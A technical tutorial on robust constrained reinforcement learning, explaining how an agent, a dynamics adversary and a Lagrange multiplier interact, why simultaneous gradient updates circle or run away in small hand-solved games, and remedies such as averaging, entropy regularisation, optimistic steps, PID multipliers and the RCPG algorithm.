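# Three-player training of a constrained agent, a disturbance adversary and a Lagrange multiplier

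## The three players and what each one optimises

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, then receives a reward and observes a new state. Training adjusts the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, to maximise the total reward. This leaves out two things an engineer usually cares about. Some behaviour should stay within a limit even when exceeding it would earn more reward, and the simulator used for training never quite matches the machine on which the policy will run. The usual remedy for the first problem is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on exceeding the limit that rises and falls during training. One remedy for the second is an adversary, which alters the simulator to the agent's disadvantage. A training loop with both has three players, and the best choice for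 each depends on the current choices of the other two.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) uses a self-driving car to introduce the combined problem. The car has to drive efficiently and keep a safe distance from obstacles, whatever the weather, the road or the condition of its parts. Suppose the reward at each time step is the distance covered, and the cost is one unit for every step the car spends too close to the vehicle ahead.

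### A budget and its price

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of such a task. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics P, which assign a probability to every possible next state given the current state and action. Two totals describe how a policy does under given dynamics:

V(π, P) = expected sum of γᵗ rₜ  and  C(π, P) = expected sum of γᵗ cₜ

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. V is the reward return and C is the cost return. The solution to a constrained MDP (CMDP) is the policy π with the highest V among those with C(π, P) ≤ d, where d is the budget and P is one fixed set of dynamics. The limit applies to an average, so a car that tailgates on one trip and hangs back on the next can still satisfy it.

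Most algorithms fold the limit into the score. The Lagrangian does this with a single non-negative number λ:

L(π, P, λ) = V(π, P) − λ(C(π, P) − d)

At λ = 2, each unit of cost above the budget takes two units off the score, and each unit of unused budget adds two. The right value of λ is not known beforehand, so training learns it by updating λ to max(0, λ + η(C − d)) after each round, where η is a small step size. λ rises when the cost C exceeds the budget d and falls towards zero when C is below d. This update is gradient descent on L with respect to λ, so the multiplier's objective is to minimise the agent's score.

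### The adversary and its uncertainty set

Everything so far assumes that P is right. In practice, an engineer estimates it from a finite log of drives, and the estimate, P̂, is the nominal model. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that returns depend on the entries of P̂ in a complicated way, so a policy that does well under P̂ may do badly under dynamics quite close to it. A robust MDP replaces the estimate with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of plausible dynamics, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set, max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P). Researchers commonly read this as a zero-sum game against an adversary, sometimes called Nature, that picks P. In Grand-Clément's basic version, the adversary commits to one P before the run begins, while the agent can respond to each state as it comes.

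How big should the set be? Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, ties its size to the data. For each state and action he admits every next-state distribution within an L1 distance α of the nominal one, meaning that the absolute differences in probability sum to at most α. With n observations of that state and action, m states and k actions in all, and a permitted failure probability δ, the radius is

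α = √( (2/n) · ln(2ᵐ · m · k / δ) )

The true dynamics then lie inside the whole set with probability at least 1 − δ. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. The adversary has the most freedom to change the dynamics in situations the car has rarely encountered.

Much of the field's mathematics relies on a further property of these sets, called rectangularity. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the two common versions. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the transitions for every state-action pair independently. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses independently for each state, but its choices for different actions at the same state may constrain each other. Real disturbances are often not rectangular. Brake wear affects a car at every speed, so a realistic set would tie the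 transitions at 30 km/h to those at 100 km/h, whereas a rectangular set lets the adversary fit worn brakes at one speed and new ones at the other.

Rectangularity makes the adversary stronger than the environment it represents, and Kitamura, Ghosh and their co-authors note that the sa-rectangular version can produce overly conservative policies. But it also makes the worst case easier to compute. Grand-Clément shows that under s-rectangularity, finding the worst dynamics for a fixed policy is itself an ordinary MDP, in which the adversary's actions are the transition probabilities available at each state. The adversary can therefore solve the problem state by state. Without rectangularity, the same task can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time.

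### Three players on two sides

The robust constrained MDP (RCMDP) combines the budget with the uncertainty set. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) gives its strict form, which is to maximise the lowest V over the set while keeping the highest C over the set at or below d. A policy counts as safe only if it stays within budget under every dynamics in 𝒫.

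The three-player form of the same problem is

max over π, min over P in 𝒫, min over λ ≥ 0 of V(π, P) − λ(C(π, P) − d)

For a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, if the cost is within budget, λ = 0 is optimal for the multiplier and the score is V. If the cost exceeds the budget by any amount, the multiplier can grow without limit and drive the score to minus infinity. The adversary then chooses the P in 𝒫 that gives the lowest score. A policy scores minus infinity if any P in 𝒫 breaks the budget, and otherwise scores its lowest V over 𝒫. Maximising over π therefore recovers the strict RCMDP.

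Papers that minimise costs instead of maximising rewards describe the same game with every sign reversed. Maximising V becomes minimising −V, so the problem becomes min over π, max over P, max over λ of −V + λ(C − d). Bossens and Nitanda (2025) use this min-max-max form in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, with the budget absorbed into the cost so that the limit is zero.

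In either convention, the adversary and the multiplier are on one side and the agent is alone on the other, so the multiplier is mathematically a second opponent. The two opponents also affect each other. The multiplier determines how much the adversary gains by causing violations instead of just slowing the car down, and the dynamics the adversary picks determine how much constraint cost enters the next multiplier update.

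### Four things to attack

The strict problem says what a good policy is. It does not say which dynamics an algorithm should simulate while the policy is still bad and the price is still wrong, and here the literature divides. There are four possible targets:

- The reward adversary picks the P that minimises V and ignores cost.
- The cost adversary picks the P that maximises C and ignores reward.
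- The Lagrangian adversary picks the P that minimises V − λ(C − d) at the current price. The result is a shared worst case, because one set of dynamics supplies both the reward and the cost.
- Separate worst cases use two sets of dynamics at once, one minimising V and another maximising C, and the score is min V − λ(max C − d).

The reward adversary and the Lagrangian adversary can differ very little in code. Inside an L1 set, the reward adversary shifts probability towards next states with a low estimated reward return V̂. Bossens gets the Lagrangian adversary by replacing V̂ with V̂ − λĈ, where Ĉ is the estimated cost return.

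The choice also affects how the problem is defined. Bossens defines the RCMDP by taking the P that minimises V and requiring C ≤ d under that same P. He notes that one could instead use the worst P for cost. Under the reward-based definition, a policy can satisfy the constraint even if its cost exceeds d under another P in the set. Mankowitz and colleagues would reject that policy. Methods described as solving "the RCMDP" can therefore use different definitions of a safe policy.

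An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. It has one fixed driving policy, a budget of d = 3, and an uncertainty set with two members. Under dynamics A, the engine is sluggish, so the car covers less ground and gaps stay wide, giving V = 6 and C = 2. Under dynamics B, the brakes are worn, so the car carries more speed and gets too close more often, giving V = 9 and C = 5.

| Target | Dynamics picked | Score at price λ | Cost in the multiplier's update |
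|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A | 6 + λ | 2 |
| Cost | B | 9 − 2λ | 5 |
| Lagrangian, λ below 1 | A | 6 + λ | 2 |
| Lagrangian, λ above 1 | B | 9 − 2λ | 5 |
| Separate | A for reward, B for cost | 6 − 2λ | 5 |

The reward adversary picks A, where the car earns less reward and the policy is well within budget. The policy would look safe during training, so the multiplier would fall to zero. The cost adversary picks B, which reveals that the policy exceeds the budget by 2, but the reward measured there is 9, more than the car would earn with a sluggish engine.

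The Lagrangian adversary compares 6 + λ with 9 − 2λ, which are equal at λ = 1. Below that price it hurts the agent more by slowing the car, so it picks A. Above it, violations are expensive enough that B does more damage. This has an awkward consequence for the multiplier. Start the price at 0.5 and the adversary plays A, the measured cost is 2, and the update lowers the price further, until it sits at zero with the violation under B unseen. Start at 1.5 and the adversary plays B, the measured cost is 5, and the price climbs. Same policy, same set, same adversary, and the starting price decides whether training notices the problem. (With the policy also changing, a run could cross from one side to the other.)

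Separate worst cases avoid that problem, since the cost in the update is 5 at every value of λ. Mankowitz and colleagues update their multiplier this way, using the worst-case estimate of the violation. The drawback is that the score 6 − 2λ takes its distance from a car with a sluggish engine and its tailgating from a car with worn brakes, and neither A nor B produces both figures. At λ = 1 the shared worst case gives 7 and the separate one gives 4. In this example they agree only at λ = 0. In general the separate score can never be higher than the shared one, because an adversary that chooses a car separately for distance and for tailgating can still choose the same car for both.

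For a fixed policy, though, the gap disappears once the multiplier has finished minimising. In the shared case, the multiplier and the dynamics both minimise the same function, so the order of those two steps does not matter. Minimising over the multiplier first gives, for each P, V if the budget holds and minus infinity if it fails. Minimising over P then gives the lowest V in the set if every member respects the budget, and minus infinity otherwise. In the separate case, the multiplier is applied to −(max C − d). If the highest cost is within budget, the best multiplier is zero and the lowest V remains; if not, the score again falls without limit. In the car example, both cases give minus infinity, and with a looser budget of d = 6 both would give 6.

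So shared and separate worst cases define the same strict problem, and an algorithm that could compute the full infimum over λ for each policy could use either. Training algorithms usually don't compute that infimum.

### Who moves first

In the three-player form the multiplier moves after the policy. That order is faithful to the constraint and miserable to optimise, because every policy that breaks the budget scores minus infinity, whether it overspends by a hair or by a mile, and there is no slope to climb back up. Algorithms therefore tend to move λ outside the policy search and solve

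min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P) − λ(C(π, P) − d)

or its counterpart with separate worst cases. At any fixed price the agent now has a finite score to improve, and the price can adjust slowly around it. In their 2024 paper Kitamura and colleagues describe this exchange as the common move in earlier Lagrangian work on RCMDPs.

If the agent chooses its policy after the multiplier is fixed, it can respond to that multiplier, so the value is at least as high as when the agent chooses first. Strong duality means that the two values are equal.

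Strong duality holds in a CMDP under standard conditions, as another example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the brakes are certain to be worn, so only B exists, and the car has a fast policy with V = 9 and C = 5 and a slow one with V = 2 and C = 1. The budget is still 3. Tossing a fair coin before each trip to choose between them gives an average cost of exactly 3 and an average reward of 5.5, the best any mixture can do within budget. Now suppose the multiplier λ is set before the agent chooses. The fast policy scores 9 − 2λ and the slow one 2 + 2λ, and the agent takes whichever is larger. The larger score is smallest at λ = 1.75, where both equal 5.5, so the two orders give the same value. If the agent can't randomise, the best safe choice is the slow policy, worth 2, but setting λ first still gives 5.5.

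Kitamura and colleagues give the general reason. When P is fixed, reward and cost combine into a single per-step score, whose total is linear in how often the policy visits each state and action. Randomised policies can produce any mixture of two sets of visit frequencies, so a classical minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to be exchanged. However, the optimal λ does not by itself identify the optimal policy. At λ = 1.75, the fast policy, the slow policy and every mixture of the two score the same, even though the fast policy exceeds the cost budget. This kind of tie is one way a training run can start to oscillate between extremes.

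This argument fails once the adversary is added. With separate worst cases, reward comes from one P and cost from another, so the merged score is not linear in a single set of visit frequencies. A shared worst case uses one P at a time, but which one depends on the policy and the multiplier, as the switch at λ = 1 showed. Grand-Clément proves that the agent and the adversary can swap places without changing the value when the uncertainty set is compact, convex and s-rectangular, but that result is for an unconstrained problem and does not justify moving the multiplier.

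Bossens and Nitanda rely on Slater's condition. Their version requires that for every P in the set, some policy stays under budget by some margin. This is a natural condition for each P alone, but it allows a different policy for each P, while the strict RCMDP needs one policy that is safe under all of them. The two orders can then give different values, as they do in a two-state robust problem in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025). Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2026 that even near-optimal policies for RCMDPs can be NP-hard to find.

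### Scoring the finished policy

The learned price is a poor yardstick for comparing algorithms, since each run ends with its own λ and the Lagrangian pays a bonus for unused budget. Experimenters therefore often report a penalised return:

penalised return = V − w · max(0, C − d)

The weight w is fixed in advance, and slack in the constraint does not raise the score. Mankowitz and colleagues set w to 1000. Bossens set it to 500, the largest value his multiplier could take in training. The experimenter computes the score under test dynamics, which may differ from those the adversary chose. With w = 500, the fixed policy from the car example scores 6 on a test with the sluggish engine and 9 − 500 × 2 = −991 on a test with the worn brakes. An average over tests therefore depends heavily on how many of them resemble B.

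The weight's effect depends on how a paper measures cost. Mankowitz and colleagues average cost over the episode, with returns of up to 1000. Their non-robust baseline on one learning algorithm had a mean return of 673 and an overshoot of 0.18, which gave a penalised return of 491. That deduction is large, but good performance elsewhere could offset it. Bossens sums cost over the episode, so each unit of overshoot subtracts 500 points and tends to outweigh everything else. A lower weight can also reverse a ranking. With worn brakes, the fast policy beats the slow one at any weight below 3.5, regardless of the budget.

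## Why the updates circle or run away in a game solved by hand

With the multiplier outside the policy search, every player has a finite score to optimize. Training can still fail, even in games small enough to solve by hand, if the players use the obvious method. In that method, all three take small gradient steps on the Lagrangian at the same time, the agent uphill and the adversary and multiplier downhill. The games below are invented, and their arithmetic doesn't come from any paper.

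### The agent and the multiplier circle

Let the agent control a single number x, the pace at which the car drives. Pace x earns reward x and incurs cost x, and the budget is 1, so

L = x − λ(x − 1)

The best pace within budget is x = 1, and the price that supports it is λ = 1. At that price the reward for extra pace and its priced cost cancel, so the agent gains nothing by speeding up or slowing down. With step size η, the simultaneous gradient steps are

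x ← x + η(1 − λ)  and  λ ← λ + η(x − 1)

Write u = x − 1 and v = λ − 1 for the two distances from the solution. One step turns u into u − ηv and v into v + ηu. Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

(u − ηv)² + (v + ηu)² = (1 + η²)(u² + v²)

Every step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η², wherever the players are and however small η is. At η = 0.1, the squared distance grows 1% per step, so over 500 steps the distance itself grows about 12-fold if nothing clips it.

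The path spirals outward. While the car's speed is above 1, the multiplier rises. By the time the speed is back down to 1, the multiplier is too high, so the car keeps slowing down, and the multiplier starts to fall only after the speed drops below 1. The combined step is always tangent to the circle through the current position, so it lands outside that circle. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) describes the same behaviour in the even simpler game L = xy, where plain gradient steps diverge at any positive step size.

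Practical code keeps λ at or above zero, and a car's pace cannot be negative. These limits stop the growth but not the circling. With both limits and η = 0.1, the pace ends up swinging between 0 and about 2.1, and λ between 0 and about 2.2, for as long as training continues.

### Worn brakes make the spiral steeper

Now add an adversary that controls the brakes and can multiply the cost of driving by any p between 1 and 2:

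L = x − λ(px − 1)

The slope of L in p is −λx. While x and λ are both positive, the adversary lowers the score by raising p, so it goes to p = 2 and stays there. The solution moves to x = 1/2 and λ = 1/2. With u and v measured from that point, each update changes u to u − 2ηv and v to v + 2ηu, which multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + 4η².

At η = 0.1 this is 4% per step instead of 1%. With p held at 2 and no clipping, the distance grows about 18,000-fold in 500 steps. Clipping takes effect long before that, because a run that starts 0.01 from the solution spirals out to the zero limits in about 200 steps, compared with about 930 without the adversary.

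The adversary has stopped moving by this point, so only the agent and the multiplier are still moving when the updates circle or run away. Doubling the cost has the same effect as doubling both of their step sizes. An engineer who tunes η on the nominal model and then switches on the adversary therefore changes the effective step size.

### The adversary and the multiplier run away

Next, hold the policy fixed and let only the two opponents move. Take the earlier car example with a budget of 3, where dynamics A (a sluggish engine) give V = 6 and C = 2, and dynamics B (worn brakes) give V = 9 and C = 5. Let the adversary mix the two, with weight q on B. Then

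L = 6 + 3q − λ(3q − 1)

and both players descend:

q ← q + 3η(λ − 1)  and  λ ← λ + η(3q − 1)

The pair (q, λ) stays fixed at q = 1/3 and λ = 1. Away from that point, each step adds 3η times λ's deviation to q's, and 3η times q's deviation to λ's. Both signs are positive here, whereas in the pace game one was negative, which made the path curve around. A higher λ makes violations more useful to the adversary, and more weight on B raises λ. The sum of the two deviations grows by a factor of 1 + 3η per step while their difference shrinks, so the pair moves away in one of two directions, depending on whether q + λ starts above or below 4/3.

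With η = 0.1 and an even mixture, q = 1/2, the weight on B reaches zero at step 12 and λ reaches zero at step 19 if λ starts at 0.8. The adversary never presents the worn brakes again. If λ starts at 0.9, the adversary plays pure B from step 12 onwards, and λ passes 19 by step 100 and keeps rising by 0.2 per step.

The rising multiplier is at least a reasonable response, since the policy does violate the constraint under B. If the agent could change its policy, it would slow down. In the other outcome, described earlier, the multiplier is zero and the violation under B goes undetected.

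It is also stable. At λ = 0, a shift towards B raises the agent's score, so the adversary stays with A. Under A the budget has slack, so raising λ would also raise the score. The opponents can get the score below 6 only by switching to B and raising λ above 1.5 together, and neither gains by moving alone. So this run ends in a poor local solution.

A training log can help distinguish these failures. When the players circle, the cost crosses the budget repeatedly, and the average over time may be close to correct. When they run away, the multiplier moves in one direction. In a poor local solution, the curves go flat, which looks just like convergence.

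An agent and an adversary can reach a poor resting point even without a multiplier. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, study the score f = θ²ω² − θω, where the agent picks θ to maximise it and the adversary picks ω to minimise it. The equilibrium is at θ = ω = 0, with a score of 0. But both slopes also vanish wherever θω = 1/2, and there the score is −1/4. At θ = 1 and ω = 1/2, for example, the agent could score 0 by moving to θ = 0 or θ = 2. It stays at θ = 1 because the slope there is zero, even though this is its lowest possible score for that ω. The authors prove that if θω starts above 1/2, both gradient steps and extragradient steps, a variant described below, converge to a point where θω = 1/2 in the limit of small step sizes. Newton's method, which uses exact second derivatives, does not help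 either, because it never changes the product θω.

### Switching in trained agents

The circling also shows up in full-sized tasks with fixed dynamics. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curve looked steady when averaged over several runs, but a single run swung between walking normally and lying on the ground, so the walker's final behavior depended on when training stopped.

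Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trace the behaviour to ties like the one in the car example, where a fast and a slow policy scored the same at the optimal multiplier. Their agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise wants to be at the base. Equivalently, it can spend at most two thirds of its time away from each site. Flipping a fair coin between the two available actions in every state solves the problem.

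No fixed pair of multipliers makes that policy the unique optimum. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. If one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays at that site permanently. If both equal 1, every policy gets the same score, including the right one.

Training on this problem produces a policy that keeps switching. In a run of 400,000 rollouts with gradient steps on both sides, the agent's probability of staying at a site jumped between 0 and 1, neither of which meets the requirements, although the time average was still a third. The multiplier for one site crossed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000 because the agent had to relearn its behaviour, and the multiplier kept rising in the meantime. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues gave the agent the best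 policy for each multiplier value immediately, the delay disappeared, but the policy kept switching because the best response itself jumps.

### Keeping the average

One remedy is to accept the circling and use the average of the iterates. In the pace game with η = 0.1, start at x = 1.1 and λ = 1. After 500 steps the players are at x = 2.09 and λ = 0.50, but their averages are 0.99 and 0.98 because each lap visits both sides of the solution about equally. Without clipping, the circles eventually grow too large for averaging to work. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that, for a CMDP written in terms of visit frequencies, standard results in game theory guarantee that the average of the iterates converges for a broad class of update rules. These results don't guarantee that the last iterate converges.

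Most people deploy the last iterate. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that deploying the average instead requires storing every policy from training and drawing one at random, and that the constraint then holds only in expectation over the draw. In the car example, an operator who draws once between the fast and slow policies and keeps the result has an even chance of getting a car that costs 5 on every trip, against a budget of 3. Averaging the weights of the neural networks does not avoid these problems, because the resulting network does not behave like the average policy.

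Averaging over policies can still keep the cost within budget when there is an adversary. Under any one set of dynamics, the cost of a randomly drawn policy is the average of the individual policies' costs, which can't exceed the average of their highest costs over the uncertainty set. So if training measured each policy's highest cost and those costs average out within budget, the mixture is within budget under every member of the set. The argument fails if training measured cost only under the dynamics the adversary happened to choose. In the runaway towards λ = 0, for example, every measurement after step 12 comes from A, and their average is 2, well within budget.

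Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the switching but move it into deployment. They call the method state augmentation because the policy receives the current prices as an input alongside the state. During training, the algorithm samples many prices and learns a good policy for each. In deployment, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, compares what it accumulated with the requirement, updates the prices and repeats. The price thus records how far the agent has fallen behind. If some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, and the learned policies are optimal for their prices, the agent satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability one. Its expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the price's step size. In a test with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

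The drawbacks are that the system never has one fixed policy to certify and must measure the constrained quantities while operating. Adjusting the multiplier during deployment might help a car whose brakes wear out after training, since the multiplier would respond to the actual constraint violations. But the policies available at each multiplier value would still be the ones learned with good brakes, and the paper does not test a change of dynamics.

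### Slower prices and a smoother agent

Many convergence proofs use time-scale separation, which makes the multiplier much slower than the agent so that the agent nearly finishes responding to one multiplier value before the next arrives. This does little in the pace game. With separate step sizes the growth factor is 1 + η_x η_λ, so a slower multiplier gives a slower spiral that still goes outwards. The agent has no finite best response when the multiplier is below 1, because its payoff rises without limit as pace increases.

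Slowness helps once the agent's score has some curvature. Subtract (τ/2)x² from L, so that each extra unit of pace is worth a little less than the one before. The solution is still x = 1, with the price at 1 − τ, and the factor becomes

1 − η_x τ + η_x η_λ

For small steps, the spiral turns inwards exactly when η_λ is below τ. The multiplier has to be slow relative to the curvature.

In reinforcement learning the curvature usually comes from an entropy bonus, a small reward of weight τ for choosing actions less predictably. The bonus also breaks ties. In the worn-brakes example, where the fast and slow policies tie at λ = 1.75, an entropy bonus on the choice between them makes the agent pick the fast one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(7−4λ)/τ)). At λ = 1.75 this probability is 50%, which exactly meets the budget. At λ = 1.80 it falls to 45% with τ = 1 and to 12% with τ = 0.1. A small τ distorts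 the problem less but leaves the policy very sensitive to λ, so λ has to move in smaller steps.

Lu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for the last iterate. They begin with a nested method that solves the entropy-regularised problem almost completely for every new value of the multiplier λ, then cut the inner work to a single policy step. One step from the previous policy is enough to stay close to the best policy, because a small change in λ changes the best policy only slightly. They also add a small penalty on λ itself. To get within ε of the best reward and of the budget, this version needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ policy-gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a multiplier step proportional to ε⁴, so ten times the accuracy requires a multiplier step 10,000 times smaller. If the starting policy is already close to the best one for the starting λ, the number of evaluations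 falls to the order of 1/ε^3.5.

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) avoid time-scale separation because methods that use it are sensitive to their settings and hard to tune. Their regularised method uses the same step size for the policy and the multiplier λ, again with an entropy bonus and a penalty on λ. Its last policy is ε-optimal after about 1/ε⁶ iterations. They also show that training against a slightly tighter budget than the real one can remove the remaining constraint violation.

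### Steps that look ahead

Curvature changes the problem slightly in order to stabilise it. Optimistic and extragradient methods leave the problem alone and change the step. An extragradient player takes a trial step, measures the slope there, and then moves from its original position using that slope. An optimistic player saves the extra measurement by extrapolating. Instead of the current gradient it uses

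2 × (current gradient) − (previous gradient)

On a circular path the gradient turns a little at every step, and the extrapolated gradient has turned further, so it points slightly inwards. In the pace game at η = 0.1, optimistic steps shrink the squared distance by about 1% per step, almost exactly as fast as plain steps increase it. After 500 steps the distance itself is about 8% of its starting value.

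Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multiplier optimistic, which would conveniently leave the agent's learning algorithm untouched, isn't enough. In some simple games, no combination of one optimistic and one ordinary player converges, and in their demonstration the two players cycle in a closed loop. Their method, ReLOAD, therefore makes both players optimistic. They prove that the last iterate converges for updates on visit frequencies, and report last-iterate convergence in experiments with small discrete tasks and with neural networks.

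Ding and colleagues have an optimistic version that updates the policy directly and has a much faster guaranteed convergence rate than their regularised one. Its distance to the set of solutions shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, though that factor depends on the problem and could be very close to 1. The proof assumes that all optimal policies share the same state-visit frequencies and that every state has some chance of being the starting state. In their small test, an ordinary primal-dual method oscillated and ended on a policy that broke the constraint. The optimistic method hardly oscillated, satisfied the constraint and reached the highest reward of the four methods compared. The regularised method's reward was slightly lower.

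### Treating the price as a controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, come at the problem from control engineering. The usual update adds up all past overspending, which makes it an integral controller, and a badly tuned integral controller oscillates a quarter-cycle behind the quantity it controls. They observed this lag between cost and price in training. Their remedy is the standard one, a PID controller, with proportional, integral and derivative terms:

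λ = max(0, K_P · (C − d) + K_I · (accumulated overspending) + K_D · (latest rise in cost))

The proportional term reacts immediately to the current violation and falls to zero when the violation ends. The derivative term responds only to increases in cost, so it can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the budget. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

In the pace game, a proportional term has the same effect as curvature. With an integral gain equal to η, the factor for the squared distance is 1 − ηK_P + η², which is below 1 whenever K_P exceeds η. This term, too, leaves the agent's objective unchanged.

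Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. The ordinary multiplier oscillated or overshot in most of the environments, and adding the proportional term damped this over a wide range of K_I while returns stayed high. Contrary to the usual advice to slow the multiplier down, increasing K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they vanished. Reward fell, however, because a very fast multiplier jumped between its extremes and the agent had little chance to learn the task. In the pace game, a faster multiplier makes the oscillations grow faster, since the growth factor rises with η_λ. A likely reason for the difference is that the robots' learning algorithm limits how far the policy can change in one update, whereas the agent in the pace game moves in proportion to the multiplier's error.

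A steady multiplier can also be wrong, so a lack of oscillation is weak evidence of a good solution. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, the PID method barely oscillated, yet its policy was far from optimal. The comparison used one small problem and one common step size, so we can't infer much from it about a tuned controller.

### The remedies with an adversary present

We can use the hand-solved games to check roughly how an adversary affects each remedy. The table gives the factor by which each step multiplies the squared distance from the rest point. A factor above 1 means the players move away from that point. Step sizes are 0.1 unless stated otherwise, and the last column shows movement along the escaping direction.

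| Update | Agent and multiplier | Same, with cost doubled | Adversary and multiplier, policy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 1.010 | 1.040 | 1.69 |
| Multiplier step cut to 0.01 | 1.001 | 1.004 | 1.20 |
| Curvature τ = 0.2 | 0.990 | 1.020 | 1.69 |
| Curvature 0.2 and multiplier step 0.01 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 1.20 |
| Optimistic steps, both players | 0.990 | 0.958 | 1.91 |
| Extragradient steps, both players | 0.990 | 0.962 | 1.93 |
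| Proportional term K_P = 0.2 | 0.990 | 0.960 | 1.97 |

With curvature alone, the updates are stable until the adversary doubles the cost. They then spiral outwards again because the multiplier's step must be below τ/4 instead of τ. The proportional term works better because the constraint violation it is proportional to also doubles. Optimistic steps also work at this step size, but they stop converging when η times the cost factor exceeds about 0.58. At η = 0.3, for example, they converge without the adversary and diverge with it.

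Nothing in the table stops the runaway, and the last three rows make it faster. Looking ahead helps when the other player's next update will oppose the current one. Here the adversary and the multiplier reinforce each other, so extrapolation moves each further in the direction it was already going. Slowing the multiplier only changes which starting points lead to which outcome. Using separate worst cases would stop the drift to zero, as in the earlier car example, because the multiplier's update would then always use the highest cost.

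The evidence from trained agents covers much less than the table does. Stooke, Calvo-Fullana, Moskovitz, Ding, Lu and their co-authors all keep the dynamics fixed, so their results apply only to the first column. Kamalaruban and colleagues train against an adversary, but without a constraint or a multiplier. To deal with the resting points in f, they add random noise to every gradient step, and they prove that on average the noise moves the players off such a point and towards the equilibrium. On simulated robots, agents trained this way did consistently better than existing baselines when test conditions differed from training. The adversary in these experiments supplied a tenth of each action, so it could imitate only changes in dynamics that a different action would have produced.

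## RCPG, an exact worst case for reward or for cost

In robust constrained policy gradient (RCPG), one of the first algorithms for RCMDPs, the adversary directly picks the worst dynamics it can find, rather than moving in small steps as it did in the hand-solved games. In *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) designed RCPG for policies that engineers train in a simulator and then move to a real machine.

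### The training loop

Before training, RCPG estimates the nominal model from data and builds an L1 set around it for every state and action, using the radius α given earlier. Each training round then goes as follows:

1. In the current state, the agent samples an action from its policy.
2. The adversary looks at the estimated return from each possible next state. Within the L1 set, it finds the probabilities that make the expected return lowest.
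3. The simulator draws the next state from those probabilities and records the reward and cost. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the trajectory ends.
4. Working backwards from the end, the algorithm adds up the discounted reward g and cost h that followed each action.
5. It makes each action more or less likely in proportion to g − λh, then moves λ in proportion to the overspend. The multiplier takes smaller steps than the policy.

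Moving an amount ε of probability from one next state to another changes two entries by ε each, which uses 2ε of L1 distance, so the adversary can move at most α/2 in total. This allows a shortcut for step 2. The adversary sorts the next states by value and moves up to α/2 of probability to the lowest from the highest, then from the second highest if the highest runs out. According to Bossens, this takes time proportional to S log S for S states.

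The worst case is exact only for the values used to compute it. These are estimated from sampled trajectories, and an error in them can make the calculation assign probability to the wrong state.

Two details in the 2020 pseudo-code are worth checking before implementing RCPG. First, the pseudo-code minimises costs, yet it picks the transition with the lowest expected cost and updates the policy by gradient ascent. The steps above use the signs that fit rewards. Second, it appears to update λ at every step of the backward pass, comparing the cost from that step onwards with the budget for the whole trajectory. Suppose a trajectory costs 1 at each of ten steps, without discounting, and the budget is 6. The total cost of 10 is over budget, but the ten differences run from 1 − 6 to 10 − 6 and add up to −5, so λ falls when it should rise.

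### One set of dynamics for both terms

Russel and his co-authors start from separate worst cases for reward and cost. Because a real system produces reward and cost along the same trajectory, they conclude that the designer should pick one of the two worst cases and use it for both terms. In a follow-up, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021), Russel, Benosman and colleagues suggest that the designer could also use whichever worst case gives the higher objective while satisfying the constraint, which would be the less harsh of the two for the agent.

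An invented example shows how much the choice matters. After some action, the car can end up in one of three states: fast in dense traffic, slow in light traffic, or stalled. Their values are 10, 4 and 0, their costs are 5, 1 and 0, and their nominal probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The L1 radius is 0.4, which corresponds to about 77 observations with three states, two actions and 90% confidence. With this radius, either adversary can move up to 0.2 of probability between states.

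| Dynamics | Fast, slow, stalled | Expected value | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Worst for reward | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Worst for cost | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 8.2 | 3.8 |

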